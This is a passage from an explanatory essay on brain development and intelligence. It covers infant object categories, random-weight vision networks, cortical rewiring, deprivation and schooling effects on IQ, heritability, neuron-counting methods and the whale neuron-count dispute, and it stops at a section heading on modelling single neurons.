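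At two months, infants' brain patterns already separated living from inanimate things and distinguished objects by size, according to Nature Asia (2026). The patterns correlated with those of adults, and the match became stronger by nine months, as The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age* reports. Particle.news' *Babies Show Brain-Based Object Categories at Two Months, Researchers Report* says that the difference between living and inanimate things was much clearer at nine months, when 66 infants gave usable data.

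The finding seems to contradict *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, which found no reliable preference for faces at three to four months. But that study had only 17 infants of that age, and it used scalp recordings to look for stronger responses to one category than to the others. A patch of cortex can respond equally strongly to faces and trees but with different patterns of activity, and MRI detects such patterns better than scalp recordings do.

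Ratan Murty, a psychologist at Georgia Tech who commented on the MRI study, pointed out that a region on the underside of the brain that handles complex features matured before another on the side. That counts against the common assumption that development proceeds from simple features to complex ones, whether learning or a genetic timetable drives that development.

Two-month-olds have had plenty of time to learn, so the result can't show what was there at birth, and Nature Asia leaves that question open. The patterns may also reflect shape and texture more than category. Animals tend to have curved outlines and furniture straight ones, so a visual system that responds only to curves would separate the two without recognizing either as a category.

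### Networks with random connections

Researchers can use artificial networks to test how much a visual system could do without learning. Networks trained to recognise pictures predict activity in the visual cortex well. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner (2025) tested whether the training is responsible by comparing dozens of networks with random weights to brain recordings from monkeys and people.

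The usual comparison has three steps:

1. Researchers show the same images to the network and to the animal or person, and record the output of every unit in the network.
2. For each recording site in the brain, they find the weighted sum of unit outputs that best predicts its response to most of the images.
3. They use the same weights to predict the responses to images they held back.

ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that convolutional networks with random weights came close to the performance of classic trained models, but only if each stage of the network summarised larger areas of the image and had many more kinds of filter than the stage before. Enlarging other designs helped much less. The explanation resembles Byrnes's account of granule cells. If a layer has enough random filters, some combination of them will be close to whatever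 a given neuron in the brain responds to.

However, the second step is also a form of learning, and it uses data from the brain the network is supposed to resemble. A good score means that the useful information is somewhere among the network's outputs, but a newborn animal would still have to find it. Predicting a neuron's response is also different from recognising a dog. The design of a convolutional network is not neutral either, since engineers devised it for images, partly with the visual cortex in mind. In their commentary *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, Wang and Ponce (2025) write cautiously that structure alone "can help to explain" the similarity.

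Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, used a computer search to find network designs that best matched the brain with random weights. The designs it found matched the brain better than trained networks did. The comparison was a little unfair, because the search had selected designs for this score, while the trained networks had learned to classify pictures. But evolution also selects designs by their results, and the selected designs, once trained, classified pictures about as well as competitive networks.

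Training still seems to add something. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) varied the size of a family of vision networks, the length of their training and the kind of images they were trained on, and found that all three affected how closely the networks resembled the human brain. The networks quickly came to resemble early visual areas but needed much more training to resemble later areas, including the prefrontal cortex. If the same is true of brains, structure might account for much of early vision but much less of how people use it.

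### Cortex that receives a different input

Cannell's answer to the brain's regular layout relied on experiments in which the hearing cortex of ferrets received signals from the eyes. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT carried out these experiments from the 1980s onwards. Ferrets are born with very immature brains. In newborns, the researchers removed the usual destinations of fibres from the eye and cut the pathway that carries sound to the thalamus, the relay station below the cortex. Fibres from the eye then grew into the hearing part of the thalamus, which passed visual signals on to the hearing cortex.

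Neurons there became selective for lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex normally are. They formed a map in which neighbouring neurons preferred similar angles, though it was less orderly than a normal one. In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested what such animals saw. They rewired only one half of each ferret's brain, then trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a light and another after a sound. During training, they showed the lights only to the normal half. When they later showed a light to the rewired half, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. The ferrets stopped responding to these lights after the researchers destroyed the rewired hearing cortex.

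So hearing cortex can support a form of vision if it gets visual input early enough. But the ferrets' sight on that side was poorer than normal, and the wiring between the thalamus and the cortex kept features of its original layout. Because the experiment changed the cortex's input from the start of life, it can't separate the effect of seeing from that of the spontaneous waves of activity the eye produces before it opens.

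People who are blind from birth provide a natural version of the experiment. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and in 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues showed that this activity helps blind people read by touch. When they disrupted the region with magnetic pulses, people who had been blind since early childhood made more mistakes in identifying raised letters by touch, but sighted people did not. In 2000, researchers described a woman, blind from birth, who could no longer read Braille after strokes damaged her visual cortex on both sides, although her sense of touch seemed normal. Marina Bedny and colleagues later found that parts of the visual cortex in people born blind respond to the meaning and grammar of sentences.

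Learning to read also changes what a part of the cortex does. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a brain area for it. Yet in literate people, a patch on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere responds strongly to written words, and it is in nearly the same place whatever script they read. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 adults, including some who had never learned to read and some who had learned only as adults. The better a person could read, the more strongly the patch responded to writing. Its response to faces was slightly weaker in people who could read.

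Wiring that exists before a child learns to read may explain why the reading area forms in a consistent location. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues (2016) scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. The long-distance connections of each child's cortex at five predicted where the reading area would appear. Dehaene thinks that reading "recycles" cortex that is suited to it because it already handles fine visual detail and has links to the language areas. On this account, experience produces the reading area in a location set by earlier wiring.

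Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that scientists should stop describing any of these cases as cortex taking on a new function. They think the regions involved already had weak inputs from other senses and the capacity to process them, and that blindness or surgery only strengthened what was there. They can point to studies in which sighted people's visual cortex responded to touch after a few days of wearing a blindfold, far too soon for new long-distance connections to grow. Their argument challenges the idea that cortex can take on any function, but it is compatible with cortex learning, since strengthening a latent connection is also a response to experience.

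### Deprivation and schooling

None of these experiments measures intelligence. The best evidence that experience affects it comes from a study of abandoned children in Romania. At the end of the 1980s, many of these children lived in state institutions, where few adults talked or played with them. For the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox, Charles Zeanah and colleagues recruited 136 children from such institutions, all younger than about two and a half. They randomly assigned half to foster families, which the project recruited and supported, while the other half remained in the usual care.

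The table gives the average scores the team published in 2007, along with those of local children who had never lived in an institution. The team used different tests at the two ages, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Group | Score at 42 months | Score at 54 months |
|---|---|---|
| Remained in institutional care | 77 | 73 |
| Moved to foster families | 86 | 81 |
| Never in an institution | 103 | 109 |

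Because children were assigned to foster families at random, foster care must have caused the difference of eight or nine points between the first two groups. That difference probably understates the effect, since some children in the first group later left their institutions but still counted as part of it. Children who moved to foster care earlier, especially before age two, generally did better. The gap between the first two groups and the third is much harder to interpret. Abandoned children may have had worse nutrition or care before birth, and their parents may have differed from other parents in ways that affect test scores.

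Severe neglect is unusual, so the study is weak evidence about differences among children in ordinary homes. But it shows that a human brain needs more than inherited instructions to reach its normal abilities. Foster families provided conversation, affection, play and toys together, so the study doesn't show which of these mattered, or whether neglect mainly deprived the children of data or harmed their brains through stress.

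School is a more ordinary kind of experience. People who stay in school longer have higher IQs, but part of the reason is that children who score well tend to stay. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people, that used one of three ways to get around this problem:

- Some studies tested people before and after their schooling and adjusted for the earlier score. An additional year of education raised IQ by about 1.2 points.
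- Some compared people just before and after a law raised the school-leaving age, which gave about 2.1 points a year.
- Some compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school. These children are almost the same age but differ by a year of schooling, which gave about 5.2 points.

The overall average was about 3.4 points. The three estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A child who has just had a year of school may do well on a test because lessons resemble tests, while studies of older people measure what remains decades later. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found that gains lasted into old age. The studies estimate the effect of one more or one fewer year for people who already had many, so we can't multiply 3.4 by twelve years and credit school with 41 points. Higher test scores might also come from particular skills, such as vocabulary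 and concentration, without much change in a person's ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

### What heritability measures

People who doubt that schooling matters much often point out that IQ is highly heritable. Heritability estimates from twin studies are often around 50% in childhood and higher in adults, but a figure of 50% doesn't mean that half of a person's intelligence is innate and half comes from experience.

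It describes differences between people. Suppose that the IQ scores in a population have a variance (a measure of how widely they spread) of *V*. If the effects of genes and of everything else simply add up and are independent of each other, *V* = *V*_G + *V*_E, where *V*_G is the variance due to genetic differences and *V*_E is the rest. Heritability is then

*h*² = *V*_G / (*V*_G + *V*_E).

Researchers usually estimate heritability (*h*²) from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest model, *h*² is therefore twice the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations. If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.85 and fraternal twins' at 0.60, heritability is 2 × 0.25, or 50%.

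IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so their variance is 225. The table starts with a heritability of 50% and shows two changes that don't alter anyone's genes.

| Situation | Average IQ | *V*_G | *V*_E | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 112.5 | 112.5 | 50% |
| Everyone gets an additional year of school, worth 3 points | 103 | 112.5 | 112.5 | 50% |
| Children's surroundings become half as varied | 100 | 112.5 | 56.25 | 67% |

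An additional year of school that raises everyone's ability by the same amount leaves heritability unchanged. More equal conditions raise heritability without making anyone's intelligence more innate. For example, heritability would be higher in a country that gave every child an excellent education than in one that educated only some children.

Heritability also omits whatever people have in common. Nearly everyone has the inherited plan for ten fingers, and most people with fewer lost some in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is close to zero. The philosopher Ned Block used this example to show that a trait can be thoroughly innate and hardly heritable. If all human infants inherit the same preparation for language, it adds nothing to *V*_G. Differences between people and chimpanzees don't enter the calculation either.

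High heritability can depend on experience. A child with a genetic inclination towards books may read more, get more encouragement from teachers and learn more words. In a twin study, the larger vocabulary counts as genetic because identical twins are likely to share the inclination, but the child still learned the words by reading. This may explain why Claire Haworth and colleagues (2010), who pooled about 11,000 pairs of twins, found that the heritability of intelligence rose from 41% at age nine to 55% at twelve and 66% at seventeen. If heritability measured how little an ability depends on experience, it would have fallen, since a seventeen-year-old has had nearly twice as much experience as a nine-year-old.

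A heritability estimate also applies only to the population it came from. Eric Turkheimer and colleagues (2003) found that among seven-year-old American twins, genes accounted for most of the variation in IQ in well-off families and almost none in poor ones. Later work by Elliot Tucker-Drob and Timothy Bates found a weaker version of this pattern in the United States and did not find it in western Europe or Australia. Few twin studies include children from places like the Bucharest institutions, so we could not infer how much a child loses there, even from a heritability of 80%.

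### Where the results disagree

Much of the evidence for innate structure concerns early development or coarse organisation, while much of the evidence for the effects of experience concerns later development or finer detail. Innate structure and experience can both shape the same patch of tissue. Leonard White, David Fitzpatrick and colleagues raised ferrets in the dark and found that neurons in the visual cortex still became selective for the angle of a line, though less sharply than usual. In a later study, neurons in ferrets without visual experience did not become selective for the direction in which a line moved. Whether ferret vision is innate therefore depends on which property is meant.

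Faces are a harder case because researchers disagree about whether a brain must see faces to develop a face area. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues (2017) raised three monkeys without letting them see any faces. The monkeys developed patches of cortex that responded to hands, as other monkeys do, but not the usual patches for faces. Murty and colleagues (2020) scanned people born blind while they felt 3D-printed faces, and found a region that preferred faces in about the same place as in people who can see.

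The two results are compatible if the face patch's location depends on early wiring and the patch needs some contact with faces, through any sense, to develop. Blind people have touched faces and heard people talk about them. This would match the reading patch, which appears in a predictable place but only in people who have learned to read. But species might differ, and researchers have no comparable group of people who have had no contact with faces.

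The experiments that come closest to isolating what all people inherit raised apes in roughly human conditions. In the 1930s and 1950s, American psychologists brought up young chimpanzees in their own homes. One chimpanzee, Viki, learned to say only about four words after years of training. Apes lack the vocal control for speech, so her failure exaggerates the difference between apes and children in learning language. In the late 1980s, researchers tested Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among people using a keyboard of symbols, on 660 spoken requests. He carried out about 72% of them correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl given the same requests. A child's language normally becomes far richer within a year or two of that age, but Kanzi's never did. He learned a lot from experience, but something in the child's brain that his lacked must account for the remaining difference.

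## Neuron counts and intelligence across species and people

Kanzi's brain may have fallen short of a child's simply because it had fewer neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who led the elephant count, argues that differences in neuron count largely explain why people are more intelligent than other animals. By her team's counts, the human cortex has about twice as many neurons as that of a gorilla or an orangutan. To test her argument, researchers have to count the neurons in many brains and compare the counts with what the animals can do, and both are difficult.

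### Two ways to count billions of cells

The older method, stereology, counts cells in sampled slices of brain. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) used it in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* to study the neocortex of ten pilot whales, which are large dolphins. The neocortex is the layered sheet that makes up nearly all of the cortex in large mammals.

1. They cut one hemisphere from each animal into slabs and measured the volume of the neocortex.
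2. They took small bars of tissue from random positions and cut a thin section from each.
3. Under a microscope, they counted the neurons inside small frames, each covering 0.00009 cubic millimetres of tissue.
4. They divided the number of neurons by the total volume of the frames, then multiplied this density by the volume of the neocortex.

The researchers counted about 200 neurons in each animal. At the density they found, the counting frames together covered less than a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and this sample had to represent a neocortex of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres.

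Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced a different method in 2005, the isotropic fractionator. "Isotropic" here means the same throughout, and the method makes brain tissue uniform by dissolving it. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017) describe the procedure in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*:

1. Researchers weigh a piece of brain and grind it in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. Each brain cell normally has one nucleus.
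2. They add a dye that makes the nuclei glow, top up the liquid to a known volume and shake it until the nuclei are evenly spread.
3. They count the nuclei in a few tiny samples of known volume and scale up to the whole liquid.
4. They add an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, and check at least 500 nuclei to find what share belongs to neurons.

Suppose a 100-nanolitre sample contains 120 nuclei. A 50-millilitre flask holds 500,000 such samples, so the tissue had 60 million cells. If 40% of the nuclei carry NeuN, 24 million of those cells were neurons.

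A well-shaken liquid has no crowded or sparse regions, so it doesn't matter where the samples come from. But the method depends on the antibody reacting with NeuN, which a few kinds of neuron lack, and preservation can spoil the reaction. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues had to identify a hyena's neurons by the appearance of their nuclei, because the brain had spent too long in fixative.

The method has changed one standard belief. For half a century, textbooks said the human brain had ten glial cells (which support neurons) for every neuron. *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016) reports that it has fewer than one glial cell per neuron.

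### How firm the human figure is

The famous figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four men aged 50 to 71. Goriely points out that the average of four brains can lie a long way from the average of all brains. The usual 95% range for a population average is

*m* ± *t* × *s*/√*n*,

where *m* is the sample's average, *s* is its standard deviation (a measure of spread), *n* is the number of brains, and *t* is a factor that grows as samples get smaller. Here *m* is 86.1 billion, *s* is 8.1 billion, *n* is 4 and *t* is 3.18, so the range is 86 ± 13 billion, or 73 to 99 billion.

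Lent's group later dissolved the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion neurons. The counts ran from 61 to 73 billion, so the two ranges barely touch. The women's brains were lighter on average. Scaling up their average count in proportion to brain weight would give 79 billion, but Goriely found no clear link between weight and neuron count among the five. The lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion.

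Lent replied in the same journal with *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He stressed the difficulty of research on post-mortem brains and recommended caution in using such numbers. Only counts from more brains could narrow the range.

The neuron count of the human cortex is uncertain too. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and individual brains ranging from 7.2 to 32 billion. The lowest individual count is above the count for the elephant's cortex but below a typical gorilla's. Comparisons between species are therefore safest when the counts differ several-fold.

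### A primate brain, scaled up

Herculano-Houzel's central claim is that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger. She bases this on how the weight of the cortex grows with its number of neurons. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, describe this relationship as a power law, in which weight is proportional to *Nᵃ*, where *N* is the number of neurons. The exponent *a* is about 1.09 for primates and 1.58 for other mammals. A cortex with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 12 times as heavy in primates and 38 times as heavy in other mammals.

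The difference arises because other mammals' neurons tend to get larger as they become more numerous, while primates' neurons hardly do. By the formula for other mammals, a cortex with 16 billion neurons would weigh about 19 kilograms. This is only a rough guide, since it is far beyond the size of any brain researchers have measured. On this account, our ancestors needed only a larger version of the existing primate brain, not a new principle of brain design.

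Earlier researchers often compared species by the encephalisation quotient, the ratio of a brain's actual weight to the weight expected for the animal's body. People score 7–8 and African elephants 1.3. But capuchin monkeys score higher than the great apes, whose behaviour is more flexible. Herculano-Houzel proposed counting neurons instead. The table shows some of her team's counts, made by dissolving brain tissue.

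| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the cortex | Neurons in the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,509 g | 16.3 billion | 86 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 5.6 billion | 257 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion | 57 billion |
| Brown bear | 315 g | 0.25 billion | 9.6 billion |
| Lion | 199 g | 0.55 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Dog | 86 g | 0.53 billion | 2.3 billion |
| Cat | 35 g | 0.25 billion | 1.2 billion |
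| Raccoon | 34 g | 0.44 billion | 2.1 billion |

People have by far the most cortical neurons, although the elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as ours. According to Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, the elephant's cortex has about 11,000 neurons under each square millimetre of surface, compared with 80,000 in ours.

The elephant is the best-known success of the theory, but it also forced a change to it. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum tracks cognitive ability best. By that measure, an elephant should be about three times as capable as a person. The elephant count contradicted this proposal but supported a version based on the cortex alone. Because the elephant had influenced the revision, the theory needed support from animals that had not.

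Birds have no layered cortex like ours, but a part of their forebrain called the pallium does similar work. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported neuron counts for 28 species of bird. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and has about 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium, roughly as many as the cortex of a capuchin monkey, whose brain is nearly four times as heavy. Crows and parrots solve problems that people once thought only primates could solve, such as making tools, so neuron counts predict their ability much better than brain weight does. Reptiles fit the pattern too. Fessl's *Reptiles Are the Real Bird Brains* reports a study which found that mammals and birds have far more neurons in the forebrain and cerebellum than reptiles do.

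A brown bear's cortex weighs nine times as much as a cat's but has about as many neurons. In 2016 Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues gave zoo carnivores from 39 species a metal box with food inside. Bears were the most successful family and opened the box about 70% of the time. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues counted neurons in only one bear, and their group suspects that the energy shortage that drives bears to hibernate also reduces their number of neurons. If the count is typical, bears did well on this test despite having few cortical neurons.

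### The whale dispute

Whales are the most serious challenge to the theory. Mortensen and colleagues estimated that a pilot whale's neocortex has 37.2 billion neurons on average. The database BioNumbers cites an average of 21 billion for the human neocortex, from a study that also sampled tissue. By these comparable estimates, pilot whales have about 1.8 times as many neocortical neurons as people. Mortensen and colleagues concluded that the absolute number of neocortical neurons can't explain human cognitive superiority, at least over whales.

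Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think that sampling has greatly overestimated the neurons in whales. They dissolved the right half of one minke whale's brain, doubled the result and got 3.2 billion cortical neurons. An earlier study that sampled slices had given the species 12.8 billion. They make three arguments for the lower figure:

- The non-primate rule predicts 3.4 billion neurons for a cortex of this weight, very close to what they found.
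- The higher figure would require about 11,000 neurons per milligram of grey matter, the tissue where most neurons' cell bodies lie. Their own count was about 2,400, which is normal for such a large cortex outside the primates.
- The two methods roughly agree about the number of other cells, so a general failure to detect cells can't explain the gap.

They attribute the discrepancy to undersampling, because the earlier study counted at most 215 neurons in each brain. Neuron density also varied almost fourfold between parts of the minke's cortex, so a few small samples may not represent the whole cortex.

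But small samples alone probably don't explain the result for pilot whales. If the positions are random, counting 200 neurons gives a chance error of about 14 neurons, or 7%, because the error is roughly the square root of the count. Mortensen and colleagues give a similar figure, 8%. Chance errors should fall on both sides of the true value, yet the estimates for all ten whales were between 29 and 46 billion neurons, while Herculano-Houzel's group predicts about 3 billion. If that prediction is right, the sampled counts must also contain a systematic error, such as mistaking other cells for neurons.

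The dissolving method could also have a systematic error. If the antibody had missed 9.6 billion of the minke's neurons, they would have added only about 7% to the 133 billion other cells in its cortex, too few to show up in a rough comparison of the methods. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also cite an old direct count of 6,500–7,000 neurons per milligram in the fin whale. That density would give the minke's grey matter 7–8 billion neurons, more than twice their figure but still half the human average.

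Their lower count is better supported because it fits their results for dozens of other mammals, which they studied in the same way. But it comes from one minke whale, and pilot whales belong to the other main branch of whales. The researchers kept the left half of the minke's brain, so someone could sample slices from it and compare the two methods in the same animal.

### People without large parts of the brain

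About 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons counted in the human brain, or 80%, are in the cerebellum. If the total number of neurons determined intelligence, losing the cerebellum should severely reduce it.

Doctors in China described a woman who was born without a cerebellum, the part of the brain that normally holds most of its neurons. She didn't speak clearly until she was six or walk until she was seven. At 24 she had mild to moderate difficulty with movement and slightly slurred speech, but she was married and had a daughter. She had perhaps a fifth of the usual number of neurons, yet she did far better at human tasks than an animal with that many would.

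The cerebellum may still contribute to thought. In 1998 Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman described 20 patients with diseases confined to the cerebellum. Many had trouble with planning, abstract reasoning, finding words or judging space. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues note that the cerebellum has loops of connections with the whole cortex, and that in primates the parts linked to the prefrontal cortex have grown along with it. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* reviews this relationship across species.

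In most mammals, the cerebellum has about four neurons for every one in the cortex. The ratio is 45 in the African elephant, 37 in the brown bear and about 17 in the minke whale. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the elephant's extra neurons process signals from the trunk and from very low-pitched calls, not signals from the cortex. Neurons in the cerebellum therefore probably count towards intelligence, but not one for one with neurons in the cortex.

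A person can also do well with far fewer cortical neurons. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had this operation as children. The remaining hemisphere contained the usual brain networks, with stronger connections between them than in other people. Many patients have lasting disabilities, and these six had recovered unusually well. But their cases show that language and ordinary reasoning can survive the loss of about half the cortex's neurons, at least when the loss comes early.

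### What a bee can do with a million neurons

A honeybee has fewer than a million neurons, and its brain takes up about a cubic millimetre. Bees can still learn a rule such as "choose the pattern that matches the one you just saw" and apply it to new patterns. Bumblebees that watched another bee roll a small ball to a target for sugar learned to do the same.

In *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009), the biologists Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven used such abilities to challenge the assumption that more neurons make an animal more intelligent. They cite models in which very small networks can count, attend to one thing at a time or sort objects into categories. Large animals need larger neurons partly because signals have further to travel. Large brains also repeat the same circuits many times. Chittka and Niven think this repetition adds precision, detail, storage and the capacity to do several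 things at once, but seldom produces a new kind of ability. They expect the way circuits connect to matter more.

Bees can compare quantities, but very imprecisely, which fits this view. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* (Bryer, Koopman and colleagues, 2022) reports that bees rewarded for correct choices told four items from eight only 54% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. When the experimenters also punished mistakes, the bees scored 64%.

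Bryer and colleagues then asked what predicts this precision in 33 species of birds and mammals, using 49 studies of 672 animals. They described each species by a Weber fraction, *w*. An animal's typical error in representing a quantity *n* is *w* × *n*. An animal with a *w* of 0.25 would choose the larger of four and eight items about 96% of the time, and one with a *w* of 0.5 about 81%.

The two strongest predictors of *w*, even after the researchers allowed for how closely the species are related, were general ability on unrelated tests and the density of neurons in the cortex (or, in birds, the pallium). The density result supports the idea that neurons matter, but Herculano-Houzel's theory is about the number of neurons. Bryer and colleagues had real neuron counts for only 12 species. For other primates, they calculated the count from brain weight, so those species can't be used to test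 whether neuron number is a better predictor than brain size.

Chittka and Niven make a good case that simple versions of many abilities need few neurons, but more neurons may also make new abilities possible. A small network that sorts a few patterns is weak evidence of how many neurons an animal needs for a language with thousands of words.

### Why comparisons between species are noisy

In *The Relationship between Cognition and Brain Size or Neuron Number*, Barron and Mourmourakis (2024) accept that species with more neurons tend to do better on some tests, but they call the correlations very noisy. The correlations also weaken as researchers add more distantly related groups of animals. If neuron number had the same effect in every group, a wider range of brains should make the pattern clearer. Barron and Mourmourakis propose modelling how networks of different sizes and structures could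 produce particular abilities.

Researchers can rely too heavily on neuron counts, as a dispute about dinosaurs shows. Herculano-Houzel estimated neuron counts for large meat-eating dinosaurs from fossil skulls, and suggested that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had primate-like numbers and shared some mental abilities with monkeys and apes. *How smart was T. rex?* (2024) estimated much lower counts and called neuron number a flawed guide to the intelligence of extinct animals.

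In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) accept that neurons matter but consider their number only one of many influences on intelligence. After the minke whale count, they withdrew their earlier argument that whales have more cortical neurons than people but are no more intelligent. They still object that neuron number rises with body weight, which explains about 80% of the variation in forebrain neurons among mammals and 90% among primates. Larger animals may need many of those neurons to sense and control larger bodies.

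Body size does not fully explain how many cortical neurons a primate has, though. A gorilla usually weighs more than a person but has about half as many. When species differ by a factor of a thousand in body weight, a rule can explain 90% of the variation and still miss a twofold difference, which may be the one that matters most for human intelligence.

Related species also tend to resemble each other, so ten species of monkey are not ten independent tests. According to Caspar and colleagues, only one study so far has combined real neuron counts with statistics that allow for shared ancestry. It found that how often wild birds invent new ways to find food is linked to both their absolute number of neurons and their number relative to body size. That is good evidence of a link, but only for this one ability in birds.

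Researchers also have no test of intelligence that works for all animals. A puzzle box suits a raccoon's paws better than a whale's flippers, and the bees' scores depended on whether mistakes were penalized. Bryer and colleagues had to combine three kinds of task and adjust for their differences. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* describes a widely used set of primate scores as neither accurate nor comprehensive. In that set, body size seems to predict a species' ability better than brain size does. An error of a few places in the ranking can change which brain measure best predicts ability.

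### Breeding animals for larger brains

Comparing animals of one species avoids some of these problems, because they can all take the same test. Researchers have bred guppies for larger or smaller brains. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported that females from the large-brained lines learned to tell quantities apart better. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* later showed that selection had changed the number of neurons as well as brain size.

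The guppy experiment is better evidence than a comparison of wild species that a larger brain improves performance, because the researchers caused the difference in size. But breeding might have changed other features of the brain too, and guppy brains are tiny even after generations of selection.

Caspar and colleagues cite a study in which laboratory mice with more neurons did not behave more intelligently. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues put the natural variation in neuron number between mice at about 50% around the average. With variation that large, a strong effect should have been visible, but differences in mood, motivation and luck could have hidden a weak one.

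### Brain volume and IQ

Researchers who study people usually measure brain volume instead of counting neurons, although the human evidence ought to be the clearest because people can take the same tests. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes how the anatomist Paul Broca weighed brains in the nineteenth century to rank ethnic groups, the sexes and occupations, and wrongly concluded that "distinguished" white European men were superior. Modern studies compare individuals by scanning their brains.

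Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2022) combined 86 such studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Different reasonable ways of analysing the data mostly gave values in the mid-0.20s, with extremes of 0.10 and 0.37. Estimates have tended to fall over the years, and selective publication seems to have inflated them somewhat.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so the correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ (0.24² = 0.058). A person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would have an expected IQ 3.6 points above average (0.24 × 15). If we picked two people at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher IQ about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

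Brain size and intelligence could be correlated even if size had no effect on intelligence. Good childhood nutrition, for example, might increase both. James Lee and colleagues (2019) therefore compared siblings, who share a home. In a sample of about 1,000 people, the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 after correction for measurement error. Differences between families, such as poverty, can't explain that result, so a small causal effect of brain size is plausible.

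Men's brains are on average about 10% larger than women's, but men and women have nearly the same average IQ. So either brain size has little effect on IQ by itself, or other differences between the sexes offset its effect.

More volume also doesn't guarantee more neurons. A brain can be larger because it has larger cells, more glia or thicker bundles of fibres. Among the five women whose neurons Lent's group counted, the lightest brain had nearly the most neurons. Five brains are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ shouldn't be read as a correlation between neuron number and IQ.

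### How the brain is connected

The organisation of the brain's connections may explain more about intelligence than brain volume, which explains little. Erhan Genç and colleagues (2018) used a type of MRI that estimates how densely neurons' branches fill the cortex. People who scored higher on intelligence tests tended to have larger cortices but less densely packed branches. The researchers suggested that an efficient network can solve a problem with fewer connections and less activity.

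Ramsey Wilcox, Aron Barbey and colleagues (2026) examined the network as a whole in *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome*. The connectome is the map of the brain's connections. They combined scans of the fibres that link brain regions with scans of how the regions' activity rises and falls together, using 831 healthy young adults from a large American project. They tested four predictions about general intelligence, the ability that different mental tests have in common:

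- It should depend on many networks, not on one special region.
- It should rely on weak connections between distant regions, which help the brain coordinate.
- It should involve regions that are well placed to push the brain into new patterns of activity.
- It should depend on a "small-world" arrangement, in which most connections are local but a few long ones keep any two regions only a few steps apart.

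The results supported all four. If the theory is right, two brains with the same number of neurons could differ in intelligence because one coordinates its regions better. But these scans can't show whether a well-organised network makes a person more intelligent or whether years of learning and demanding work organise the network. The scans also measure patches of cortex that each contain many thousands of neurons. Neuron number and network organisation are also linked, because a brain that gains neurons has to reorganise its connections to keep distant regions in contact.

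### The missing count

A direct test would count the neurons in the brains of people whose IQ is known. The nine brains that Goriely reviewed can't be used for this, because the four men had passed screening for dementia and the five women had no cognitive impairment, which rules out serious decline but doesn't distinguish an IQ of 90 from one of 130. Caspar and colleagues cite human studies that used anatomical stand-ins for neuron number. These studies suggest that neuron number has a moderate effect on intelligence, and that the effect differs markedly between men and women.

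Researchers could run this test if they had enough brains. Some countries have given intelligence tests to nearly all young men called up for military service, and a brain bank could match those scores with neuron counts made decades later. If neuron number correlated with IQ as weakly as brain volume does, researchers would need about 130 brains for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

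## How much one neuron or synapse can compute and store

Neuron counts treat every neuron as equal, no matter how many brains are counted. But a granule cell in the cerebellum has about five inputs, while a large neuron in the cortex has thousands. Comparing brains with machines by neuron count has the same problem, because each artificial neuron performs only a simple sum. Estimates of how many artificial neurons it takes to match one cortical neuron range from one to about a thousand.

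### Imitating one neuron

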